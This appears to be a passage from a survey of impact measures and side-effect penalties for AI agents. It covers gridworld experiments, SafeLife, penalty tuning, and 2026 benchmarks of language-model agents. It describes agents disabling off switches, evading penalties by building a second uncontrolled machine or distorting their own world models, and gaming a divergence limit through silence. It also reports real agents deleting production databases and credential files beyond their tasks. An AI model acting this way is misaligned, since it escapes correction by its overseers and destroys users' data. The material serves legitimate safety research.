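Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals and could earn 10 on each after doing nothing. Breaking a tool would reduce the first to 4 and leave the second at 10, so the penalty is 6/20, or 0.3. Stealing a master key would raise both to 13, so the penalty is again 0.3. If the penalty counted only losses, it would be zero for the theft.

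Turner and colleagues penalise gains, even though nobody minds if an agent gets better at the right task, because people must be able to correct the agent. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve nothing more on any auxiliary goal, so avoiding the shutdown raises its ability to pursue all of them. A measure that counts only losses would not penalise this. More generally, money, access and survival help with almost any goal, so an agent that gains power becomes better able to pursue many auxiliary goals at once.

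The disadvantage is that the penalty also discourages useful gains. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising differences can obstruct desirable changes more than penalising decreases does. Counting extra deviation for harmless options never weakens the guarantee, but it makes it less likely that any useful option is left.

Turner and colleagues tested the measure on five small grids, three of which bear mainly on the choice of deviation measure. The first has a crate that can end up in a corner, the second has a person the agent can bump into, and the third has the off switch. An agent with no penalty failed all three. Agents penalized using relative reachability or a losses-only version of attainable utility protected the crate and the person but disabled the off switch. An agent penalized using the full version passed all three. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in the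 off-switch grid with full inaction as the baseline. Under both measures, the agent disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses and left it alone if the penalty also counted gains.

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass if it counted gains and used the stepwise baseline. If so, the results on these grids don't show that measuring goals is better than measuring states. The clearest advantage of goals is that they take less computation, because relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, whereas attainable utility needs only one set of values for each goal.

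For each trial, the designers generated the auxiliary goals by assigning every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They usually used 30 goals, but five were enough in the crate grid. They explain that random goals work because the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve others. For example, pushing a crate into a corner interferes with any goal that gives a high reward to states where the crate is somewhere else.

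### The SafeLife experiments

These grids had dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step according to how many live neighbours they have. In SafeLife, an agent walks around the grid creating and destroying cells. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that no cells appear or die in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by approaching it. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments like this.

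*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the attainable utility penalty to SafeLife, which has billions of states, too many to assign a random reward to each. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do on this reward, then trained on its real task with the penalty applied.

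The task was to create grey cells in marked places or to remove red ones. The grid also contained green cells, which the task reward ignored. The experimenters measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked if the agent had never acted. For comparison, they trained one agent with no penalty and another with a penalty on raw distance from the starting state. The main results, with attainable utility preservation shortened to AUP, were:

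| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with no penalty | AUP's reward, compared with no penalty | Raw distance penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Similarly few side effects, less reward |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
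| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

Raw distance did better than this section's earlier criticisms suggest. The first three tasks take place in static worlds, where the agent causes every change, and most of what it can spoil is green cells. Raw distance earned less reward because it penalised harmless changes, such as moving a crate that the agent could later put back. Its performance collapsed in the last task, partly because its starting-state baseline also penalised the agent for cells that appeared on their own.

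The results for attainable utility are impressive for a measure that contains no information about green cells, but the choice of auxiliary goal mattered. Turner and colleagues also tried a reward made from a random weighting of the image, without the compression network. Using it reduced side effects by 48% in the last task but had little effect in the other three. Increasing the number of auxiliary goals to four or eight made the results worse, although adding more had helped in the gridworlds. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who had no firm explanation for it.

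The experiments also tested each agent on the same small set of levels it had trained on. Agents trained on more levels tended to cause more side effects, although even the worst penalty setting led to fewer than using no penalty. The measure would also miss distant effects that don't alter the agent's ability to earn the auxiliary reward.

### Measures proposed since

These experiments date from a time when an agent typically learned a single game from scratch. Later proposals have changed what the penalty measures as well as how to compute it. Naiff and Goel describe one from 2022, by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, that penalises only the change in deviation from one step to the next:

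$$\gamma\, d(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) - d(s_t, b_t)$$

Suppose an agent lifts a rug, cleans under it and puts it back, so that the deviation rises from 0 to 3, stays there for a step and returns to 0. Without discounting, the ordinary penalty adds up to 6, while this one adds 3 and then subtracts it. The total over a whole episode depends only on the final deviation. This suits jobs that require a temporary mess, but with full inaction as the baseline, the subtraction would still encourage an agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

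In 2023, Naiff and Goel suggested learning the measure from human ratings of how much impact various outcomes have. A model that already knows a lot about the world would train on these ratings, perhaps as a separate classifier. They offered this as a research direction and didn't test it.

More recent methods measure something narrower than change in general, such as the harm rate in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* or the risk that Chen penalizes. Harm and risk are closer to what people care about, but the designer has to define what counts as harm.

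### Whether a measure can be neutral about values

Many researchers hoped for a measure that would need no information about what people value. Victoria Krakovna recounts on AXRP an example of Armstrong's that suggests why this is difficult. A robot passing a swimming pool knocks a bucket of water into it. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the loss may be serious if it is special in some way. Distinguishing the two cases requires some information about people's preferences.

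Any action, however trivial, is catastrophic under some possible goal. Moving a chair, for example, is catastrophic under a goal that forbids anyone ever to move it. A penalty that kept the agent's impact small under every possible goal would therefore stop the agent from doing anything. The designer must exclude some goals, which requires judging what matters.

In the feature-based measure, the designer's judgement is visible in the list of features. It is harder to see in relative reachability, which gives every state equal weight but depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose a room has one vase, whole or broken, and a rug that can lie in any of 1,000 positions, which makes 2,000 states. Breaking the vase makes half of them unreachable, so the deviation is 0.5. Gluing down the rug makes 99.9% of them unreachable, so the deviation is 0.999. Gluing the rug scores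 about twice as high as breaking the vase only because the model has more states for the rug than for the vase.

Attainable utility preservation has the best claim to neutrality, because it worked in the gridworlds with random goals. But the goals were random only within the designers' simplified description of the world, which included crates, people and switches but left out air currents and dust. If the description had included every molecule in the room, most random goals would have been about the positions and movements of air molecules.

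Random goals might still detect a gain in power, because an agent with more money and computing power could better arrange both air molecules and vases. So they seem better suited to detecting changes in the agent's general abilities than to detecting damage to a particular thing people care about, such as a vase. This doesn't settle whether auxiliary goals can stand in for an unknown ideal reward.

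Krakovna doubts that a useful measure can be value-neutral, but doesn't think neutrality matters much. A designer can include preferences in the description of the world, or give more weight to some options than others. Krakovna is unsure whether this is easier than learning human values in general, but a separate term for impact might make the reward easier for people to interpret.

Naiff and Goel are more confident that a rough measure may be enough. They argue that it needs to be accurate only for small impacts, as long as it steers the agent away from large ones. It can also overestimate impact, since that makes the agent less useful rather than less safe. And it can use features that nobody values for their own sake. Few people care about the moon in itself, but its disappearance would affect many things they do care about.

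The first two points are sound, though a measure that overestimates everything leads back to the inaction trap. The point about the moon is less reassuring, because an AI could kill everyone on Earth without disturbing the moon. Naiff and Goel require that a large change in the substitute feature imply a large change in something people value, which keeps the penalty from being wasted on harmless changes. But the argument for the penalty depends on the converse, that harm to anything people value changes some feature. Armstrong and Levinstein's enormous list addresses this, since the more varied the features are, the harder it is to do great harm without changing any of them.

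For a limited job, the list of features might not have to be so long. Engineers running an energy grid could list the hours of supply lost, the load on each line and the number of people injured. If the agent's model of the world is good enough, a penalty based on these features would reflect the danger of loosening a safety threshold, whereas one based on the number of altered files would not. The engineers wouldn't have to specify how much an injury matters compared with an hour without power, as they would for a full reward function, although scaling the features to combine them in one penalty already partly specifies this.

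## Penalty strength and agents that exploit the measure

Even a good deviation measure gives no protection until the designer decides how heavily to penalize each unit of deviation. If the penalty strength is close to zero, the agent behaves as though it had no penalty. If it is very high, the agent does nothing, because almost any useful action changes something. The strength has no natural unit, so a designer can't simply copy a value that worked in another system.

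### Whether a useful strength exists

The bound guarantees safety only if the penalty strength is at least $k$, the proxy's largest error per unit of deviation. A penalty this strong is useful only if some option earns more than $k$ per unit of deviation, and such an option is not guaranteed to exist.

If the impact measure is poor, there may be no good penalty strength. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for its production rate and penalised for the mass of waste. One reaction may produce a little waste, most of it toxic, while another produces more waste, all of it harmless. With a strong penalty, the AI shuts down the plant, and with a weaker one, it favours the toxic reaction.

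The useful range can also be missing when the measure ranks the options correctly. Suppose the careful option is safe and the reckless one is a disaster:

| Option | Proxy gain | Deviation | Score at strength 3.1 | Score at strength 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 2 | 1 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Reckless | 18 | 6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

When the strength falls below 3, the agent switches from doing nothing to the reckless option. It doesn't choose the careful option at any strength. Either a hard limit of 2 on deviation or a ceiling on the task reward would solve the problem in this example. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend the ceiling. If the task reward is capped at 2, the reckless option scores $2 - 6\lambda$, and the agent prefers the careful option at every strength between 0 and 2.

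Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry is that low impact may be incompatible with doing anything noticeable. People might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had acted, which could affect economic policy or the future of AI research. If the AI can predict such effects, every useful action has a high impact and no penalty strength works.

Their answer is to exempt the effects that the designers want. For example, the penalty could ignore the content of the AI's messages and cover only its other effects, though a message can be dangerous too. In a more careful version, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random draw picks one if the AI is off. The designers announce a success if the chosen stock beats all the others, which would happen by luck one time in a thousand. The penalty compares only futures that contain this announcement. The AI can make success much more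 likely, but the world should otherwise look as it would if the random draw had been lucky.

### Lowering the strength gradually

The natural way to find a good penalty strength is to start so high that the agent does nothing, then lower the strength until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because designers might take a million steps without seeing any action and then, on the next step, skip the useful range and reach the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues add that any fixed step size can skip the useful range.

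Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ran into a similar problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* when they trained a language model with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the model never learned anything. So they set a limit on the total departure instead of a fixed penalty strength.

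A designer can rule out the sudden jump under certain conditions. Suppose every dangerous plan deviates at least ten times as much as some careful plan, and the careful plan earns at least half of the task's maximum reward. As the penalty strength falls, the careful plan becomes worthwhile first, and no dangerous plan does until the strength has fallen to a fifth of that level. Halving the strength at each step will then reach the useful range, whereas subtracting a fixed amount may skip it. The designer still needs evidence that dangerous plans deviate this much more and that the measure captures the difference.

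The procedure also relies on people noticing when the agent has become dangerous. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent may foresee long-term effects that its overseers don't, so the overseers may think a penalty strength is safe when it isn't. Lindner and colleagues suggest also using a high penalty as a signal for the agent to ask its designer for feedback, which could help when the task requires a large deviation.

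### Tuning from a few trusted judgements

Recent work on language models replaces some of this trial and error with calculation. A common way to improve a model's answers is to sample $n$ of them and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. A smaller $n$ acts like a stronger penalty because it keeps the output closer to the original model's.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as $n$ grows, the average true reward under this method either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. They assume that the true reward is a bounded function of the proxy score. The result also covers other methods if stronger optimisation shifts probability towards higher proxy scores in a sufficiently regular way. The earlier example with one disastrous plan in a million fits this pattern, since its average true reward rises over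 the first dozen or so draws and then falls.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point from a sample of answers that have both proxy scores and trusted scores. The designer needs the trusted scores only once, so they could come from a stronger model that is too expensive to use all the time. A single turning point makes the search easy, but it can be a low point, where the true reward stops falling and starts to rise, instead of a peak.

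In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of scores. They tuned a method that chose among the drawn answers at random, favouring high scores. With about 50 or more draws, it earned about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring answer. They also trained small proxies to imitate a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the training labels wrong. Tuning found the peak in true reward when there was one. When a proxy disagreed with the larger model throughout, it was best to leave the original model unchanged.

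*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends HedgeTune to several models at once. Each model scores the candidate answers, and the algorithm adjusts the models' weights to maximise the trusted score on a small calibration sample. Weights can be negative, so the algorithm can still use a proxy that is reliably wrong. The paper reports better robustness to reward hacking on visual questions and mathematics problems.

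The analysis also shows why the models should make different mistakes. Suppose each model chooses between two possible answers and is right 84% of the time. Four models with independent errors can reach about 98% accuracy, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding more models can't raise accuracy above about 92%. The same reasoning suggests that using several deviation measures adds little protection if they all fail in the same cases.

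These methods suit frequent, mild errors better than rare disasters. If one answer in a million is disastrous, a calibration sample of 1,000 answers has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing one. Without one, the proxy may look reliable even at the highest scores, and the algorithm will recommend optimising as hard as possible. Trusted scores are also easier to get for chat answers than for actions whose effects take years to appear.

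### Lowering the number without lowering the impact

A deviation measure is a proxy for the changes that matter. An agent that searches hard for plans with a low measured deviation will tend to find plans whose deviation the measure underestimates. Khalaf and colleagues compare the same effect in rewards to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

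This doesn't require any intention to deceive. The reckless option from the original argument has a proxy gain of 8 and a deviation of 6, so at a strength of 4.67 it scores −20. Suppose it comes in a thousand variants, all equally harmful, and the agent's estimates of their deviation have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5. The lowest estimate will be about 1.1, which gives that variant a score of about 2.7. The careful option scores only 0.33, so the agent chooses that variant instead.

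The agent may also be able to reduce the penalty by making its own model of the world less accurate, since it uses that model to estimate its impact. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to do this is even stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal. Tampering with the reward gains the agent only the signal, whereas distorting the impact estimate frees it to pursue its real goal in the world.

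Armstrong and Levinstein consider the reply that an agent committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were equally committed, but they don't find it fully reassuring. If the programmers define the penalty as whatever a particular piece of hardware outputs, the agent can alter the hardware. Even a careful definition might miss a step that processes the inputs beforehand.

A measure can also go wrong without tampering, because the agent learns more. Naiff and Goel give the example of a person who loses their religious faith and may stop seeing private blasphemy as a serious act. Similarly, as an agent's picture of the world changes, its idea of a large impact may drift from what its designers intended. Naiff and Goel found little research on how either problem affects low-impact agents.

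### Building a second agent

In 2020 Armstrong raised a more specific objection, which Naiff and Goel summarise, to measures of what the agent itself can do, such as attainable utility preservation. Suppose an agent could score 10 on each auxiliary goal and is penalised for any change in that figure. The agent builds a second machine to pursue the task without limit and to keep the scores the first agent could get at exactly 10. The second machine could take over a city's power supply, and the first agent would incur no further penalty because its own abilities had not changed.

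The trick works only if the agent doesn't control the second machine, since otherwise the machine's powers would count as the agent's own. Building the second machine must also not incur a large penalty. According to Naiff and Goel, these conditions are easy to meet. They add that the second machine is one example of a general problem, because an agent could also persuade a person to act for it.

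The trick avoids penalties for gaining abilities but not for losing them. Yet in the gridworld experiments, only measures that included gains kept the agent from disabling its off switch. Penalties for losses have a related weakness. An agent powerful enough to rebuild a street can demolish it and incur little penalty, because it can still reach almost every state it could reach before.

One reply is to measure the state of the world instead of the agent's abilities, so that a change counts the same whichever machine caused it. The baseline still matters. Under stepwise inaction, everything the second machine does after it is built is part of the default, so the penalty has to cover all of its predicted effects when the first agent switches it on. Under full inaction, the changes are penalized for as long as they last.

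Another reply is to penalise the agent for becoming better able to do its own task, so that it can't hide a useful gain in power behind an unrelated auxiliary goal. But a penalty that compares each action with a one-step pause can still fail, because the agent can program the second machine to waste one turn if it is finished on time and none if it is finished a turn late. Building and pausing then lead to the same expected reward at every stage, so the measured gain is zero. This version also doesn't protect vases, because breaking one needn't make the agent better at its task.

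A third approach gives low impact priority over the task and requires any new agents to be controllable as well. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines five objectives in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. Their weights differ enough that the task can't outweigh the rest. If the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and a harmful action lowers the low-impact score by at least 0.1, the weight on low impact must be more than 20 times the weight on the task.

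Nayebi proves that in a one-round model the agent always waits for a person's approval, and extends the guarantee to agents that create other agents, allowing for small errors in learning and planning. Waiting for approval partly avoids the inaction trap, because a person can authorise useful work. The low-impact term still depends on the agent's beliefs about the world, so the guarantee holds only if those beliefs are accurate. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever become unsafe.

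### Staying close to a learned imitation

Designers could try to avoid these problems by penalising unusual behaviour instead of impact. If people would never build an uncontrolled second machine, an agent that behaves like people shouldn't build one either. But designers usually have only a model trained to predict human behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can stay close to such a model while doing things that no person would do.

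An agent can have a small KL divergence from an imitation of people and still diverge widely from the people themselves. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitation gives it a 1% chance because it is uncertain. An agent that matches the imitation, pressing the button 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the people.

Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and favors simpler ones, halving a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. They assume that the agent's reward is imperfect, so that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are dangerous. They prove that whenever something unprecedented happens, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward with only a small divergence from the imitator.

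The proof pairs each hypothesis about people with a modified copy that behaves identically until the unprecedented event and then switches to maximising the agent's reward. Both fit the past data equally well because the event has never happened. The copy needs a slightly longer program because it must also describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy. If this takes 30 extra bits, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of at least about one in a billion. An agent that follows the copy therefore has a total divergence of at most 30 bits, however long it runs.

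More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complex, so the switch takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

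To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. Both roles used the base model Mixtral, and the teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation, where a nat is about 1.4 bits.

The trained teachers learned to say nothing. A silent teacher often got an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its allowance early to establish the silence. Mixtral then assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used very little of the allowance. A 10-nat allowance lets the agent adopt behaviour that Mixtral would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student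 with silence. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

This result supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can exploit an imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, but it does not show that the most rewarding strategies are generally simple. The ideal imitator is also impossible to build. Even so, the result should worry designers who treat a small KL divergence as evidence of humanlike behaviour.

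The proposed solution is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. If three plausible hypotheses put the chance of an action at 20%, 5% and zero, the imitator uses zero. It asks a person for help when the hypotheses disagree too much for it to choose. With high probability, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the real human policy, and so never does anything the people would never do.

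Nobody yet knows a practical way to approximate this imitator. Using it might also rule out good work that people would do differently. In an online discussion of the result by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter argued that people can often judge an outcome, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it.

### Small impacts that add up

A penalty that works for each action can still allow a large total impact. Suppose an agent earns 5 units of proxy reward for each job and each job deviates by 1. At a penalty strength of 4.67, the agent accepts every job. Each job draws water from a reservoir. The first 500 jobs do no harm, and each has a true gain of 4. The reservoir is then too low, and every further job does 20 units of harm. After 1,000 jobs, the total true gain is −8,000.

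The designer may have measured $k$ correctly for the early jobs, but the proxy's error grew once the harm passed a threshold. Raising the penalty strength above 5 would stop every job, even the useful ones. Stopping the agent after 500 jobs requires a limit on total deviation or a penalty strength that rises as deviation accumulates.

The problem is harder with many copies of an agent. If 1,000 copies each do one job, the reservoir runs low, but it would also have run low with 999. Each copy compares the actual world with one in which it alone did nothing, so none counts the shortage as its own impact.

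Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but call this a patch that doesn't rule out further problems. It might stop AIs from relying on one another to complete a harmful plan, but it wouldn't protect the reservoir, because each AI would reason as though it were the only one drawing water. Their two laser-aiming AIs use the same kind of indifference to produce a large impact on purpose.

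A better approach is to treat all the copies as one agent and compare the world with one in which none of them acted. The copies could then share a single allowance for deviation. Cohen and colleagues recommend a similar change for language models: limiting the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token (the short piece of text a model produces at each step). An average of 0.1 nats per token sounds strict, but over the 256 tokens of their conversations it comes to 25.6 nats, more than they allowed either of their agents.

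A shared allowance limits the total but not how the agents use it. The silent teachers stayed within their limit by using much of it at the start, and a group of agents could also use its whole allowance on one harmful act. The designer also has to know which agents belong to the group, including any that the agents have built.

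## Side effects in today's language-model agents

Agents built on language models now send email, reschedule meetings and run commands on their users' computers, so their side effects can affect things people depend on. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) cites two accidents. In 2025 an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. In 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of the firm PocketOS, along with its backup. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how often agents overstep when the request is harmless and nobody is trying to trick them.

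### How often agents overstep

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the designers specify a starting state, the conditions for success and a list of permitted changes. A program then checks the log of the agent's actions and counts every other change as a side effect, except marking a message as read while dealing with it. In one task, which was to reply to a client's complaint, four of the 11 models tested sent the reply but also commented on a linked internal ticket without being asked.

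Each model attempted every task once. The models met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2%. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, but this figure covers 45 tasks in which the request is deliberately ambiguous. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email when Alice has sent two with the same subject, and the right response is to ask which one. These tasks have no success conditions, so every run on them counts as meeting the goal. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

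Qu and colleagues tested coding agents on 500 scenarios that contain traps. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another is the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and three of the four agents illustrated deleted it. Over about 7,500 runs, the rate of out-of-scope actions averaged 10.8% across the combinations of agent software and model, and ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%. These rates may be a little high, because when people rechecked 50 sampled runs, about a quarter of those flagged by the automatic rules were not violations. The recheck found no violations that the rules had missed.

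*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) reports the highest figures. Its four agents completed an average of 95.1% of 150 shell-scripting tasks, but in 58.2% of all runs the agent completed the task and also caused a particular harm. Only 37.0% of runs were both successful and safe. One task was to write a script that appends one file to another and can be run repeatedly without duplicating the text. An agent prevented the duplication by emptying the file it had copied from.

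Chen and colleagues built the benchmark by searching for failures, so these rates don't represent everyday use. They had one model slightly reword an existing task and write a test for a specific harm. If a second model completed the task and caused the harm, the task became a candidate. If not, the first model revised it, making up to five attempts in all. This produced 1,046 candidates, and the benchmark contains the 150 that AI judges rated highest. Every task had therefore already led some agent to cause harm. The agents in the final test were stronger than all the models used to build the benchmark, so the result shows that greater capability had not removed these failures. Human reviewers judged 84% of a sample of 25 tasks valid.

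### What raises and lowers the rates

The rates depend heavily on the request, the surroundings, the model and the software that runs it:

| Comparison | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| SABench: clear request, ambiguous request | 8.4% | 38.8% |
| SABench: isolated target, related records in several tools | 9.4% | 21.0% |
| SABench: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 5.5% | 25.9% |
| Qu and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands, the same model in Claude Code | 1.1% | 27.7% |
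| Qu and colleagues: prompt states what is permitted, prompt leaves this out (Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code) | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Ability alone does not explain why some models cause more side effects than others. On SABench, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes three times as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low rate of unauthorised changes partly reflects caution. It asked a question instead of doing the job on 17.3% of the clear tasks, more often than any other model.

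OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, asks before continuing, while the other three products that Qu and colleagues tested are more permissive. It also completed the most tasks (74.8%), though its figures exclude runs that timed out. This suggests that designers of agent software can prevent many side effects without retraining the model.

The effect of stating what is permitted is less certain. The comparison in the table used 76 hand-picked scenarios. For another model, GLM-4.6, removing the statement raised the rate by 17.1 percentage points in those scenarios but by only 2.6 points in the larger set, where other features also varied.

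### Authorisation as a baseline

SABench compares the agent's actions with what the user allowed. If $W$ is the set of changes the agent made and $A$ is the set of authorised changes, the side effects are

$$W \setminus A$$

which means everything in $W$ that is not in $A$. The do-nothing world does not appear. The paper describes the result as a measure of "authorization noncompliance, not realized harm".

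Qu and colleagues use a similar definition but also count unauthorised reading of sensitive places, such as folders that hold access keys. Reading a key changes nothing outside the agent, so a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing might not detect the reading until the agent used the key. Chen and colleagues check the computer's final state for harm that the user would not have expected from the request.

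Using authorisation as the baseline avoids several problems with comparing outcomes to a world where the agent does nothing. Changes the task requires no longer count against the agent, so a cook may break eggs for an omelette. Other people's changes don't count either, so the agent has no reason to take sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer eats it. Putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt would itself be an unauthorised change. Because the list covers only what the agent does directly, nobody has to predict how a small action will affect the weather, and a log of the agent's actions is enough to check compliance.

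Forgetting something is also safer in a list of permissions than in a reward function. If a user leaves an action off the list, the agent isn't allowed to take it, which makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. An agent whose designer left vases out of the reward function can break them without penalty.

But someone still has to list the changes an agent is permitted to make. SABench provides such a list for every task, whereas a real user types a sentence and leaves the agent to work out the rest. People do not always agree on what such a sentence permits. When three people judged 106 possible changes from the benchmark, they reached no clear majority on 28. The majority view matched the official list on 72 of the other 78.

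The measure also doesn't account for severity, so a stray comment on an internal ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong customer. Counting only changes that outsiders can see halves SABench's overall rate, to 7.6%, but an email to an outsider may still be trivial, and an internal deletion may be disastrous. Because one change can do unlimited harm, a count of unauthorised changes can't provide the bound on harm that the impact penalty relies on.

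Authorised actions can be harmful too. An engineer who allows an agent to edit a power grid's configuration file may have allowed it to loosen a safety threshold. The measure also misses failures to act. If an agent has permission to open the front door and leaves it open, and the wind knocks over a vase, the agent has done nothing the list forbids. Closing the door might count as a violation if the user forgot to mention it. An agent that never changes anything gets a perfect score, so a benchmark of this kind has to score usefulness separately.

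### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

One practical substitute for a numerical penalty is to ask a person before any action that would be hard to reverse. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort the operations that agents can call on other software into five classes. R0 operations only read data. After an R1 operation, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, using access it already has, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. R2 allows the restored state to differ from the earlier one in a limited way that the user accepts. R3 is the default for destructive operations inside a closed system. R4 includes disclosures to outsiders and any operation the classifier doesn't recognise. The software asks for approval for operations in R2 and above.

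This approach is similar to relative reachability but simpler. People and AI assistants judge each operation in advance, and nobody has to choose a penalty strength. Of the 536 operations classified so far, 62% are read-only and 21% are in R4.

Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs. Some contained attacks, and in 29 runs they could identify the action that served the attacker. Their full system, which also tracks whether a session has read data that could leak, would have asked for approval of that action in all 29, and a simple rule based on whether an operation reads or writes would have asked in 18. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, their system would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. So the classes did not reduce interruptions compared with the simple rule, although reducing them is one of the main reasons for wanting classes. The recordings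 also can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal.

The classes depend on debatable assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have noticed a change. One of the paper's two authors reviewed 148 operations, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and only 75 of the ratings matched the originals.

The experiments also show that undoing an action can have side effects. Suppose an agent edits a shared file, a colleague adds a paragraph, and the agent then reverses its edit by restoring a saved copy. The file is back in its starting state, but the colleague's paragraph is gone. In a similar test, deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its starting state but also deleted a row that somebody had since added. A penalty that measures change from the starting state would be zero in both cases. Merging the two sets of edits preserved the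 colleague's work when the changes were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, the merge left the conflict unresolved instead of overwriting anything.

### Training on the effects of tools

Developers can also teach a model what its tools do. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which each tool is labeled as computing, reading, writing or irreversible. A program uses the labels to check whether the agent asked for confirmation before each irreversible action. Before training, the four-billion-parameter model took irreversible actions, such as sending or deleting, without confirmation 94 times in 498 tasks. After training on correct examples, it never did so, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

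The habit of asking for confirmation did not carry over well to new tools. In a simulated online shop not used in training, the untrained model made 7 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks. The models trained on office examples made between 24 and 37, depending on the mix of training data, although they completed more tasks. They seem to have associated asking with particular tool names. Adding the effect labels to the tools' descriptions and varying some of the names in training reduced the number only from 24 to 19.

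Kovalenko and Redchych also tried three ways of training on examples of unwanted actions. On unfamiliar tasks, none of the resulting models succeeded more often than a model given the same amount of extra training on good examples. One method, which contrasts a good action with a bad one, reduced unconfirmed actions in the shop from 24 to 5, but success there fell by 16.6 percentage points. Larger models might generalise better from the same training.

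Penalising bad actions as the agent takes them has had better results. In a test of *RLVP*'s method on command-line tasks, an automatic rule flagged destructive commands during reinforcement learning. Violations fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66, and the agent took about three times as many productive actions. But it completed only about one task in ten with or without the penalty, so the test doesn't show whether a capable agent would be as useful with the penalty as without it.

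### Written guidance

The easiest way to limit side effects is to instruct the model to avoid them. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted one or two small faults into each of 400 short programs, so the smallest repair was known. Many models rewrote far more than the repair required. For one fault that needed a single-line correction, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. On average, frontier models changed about 20% more of the program than the smallest repair would have. Instructing the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced this to 13%, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

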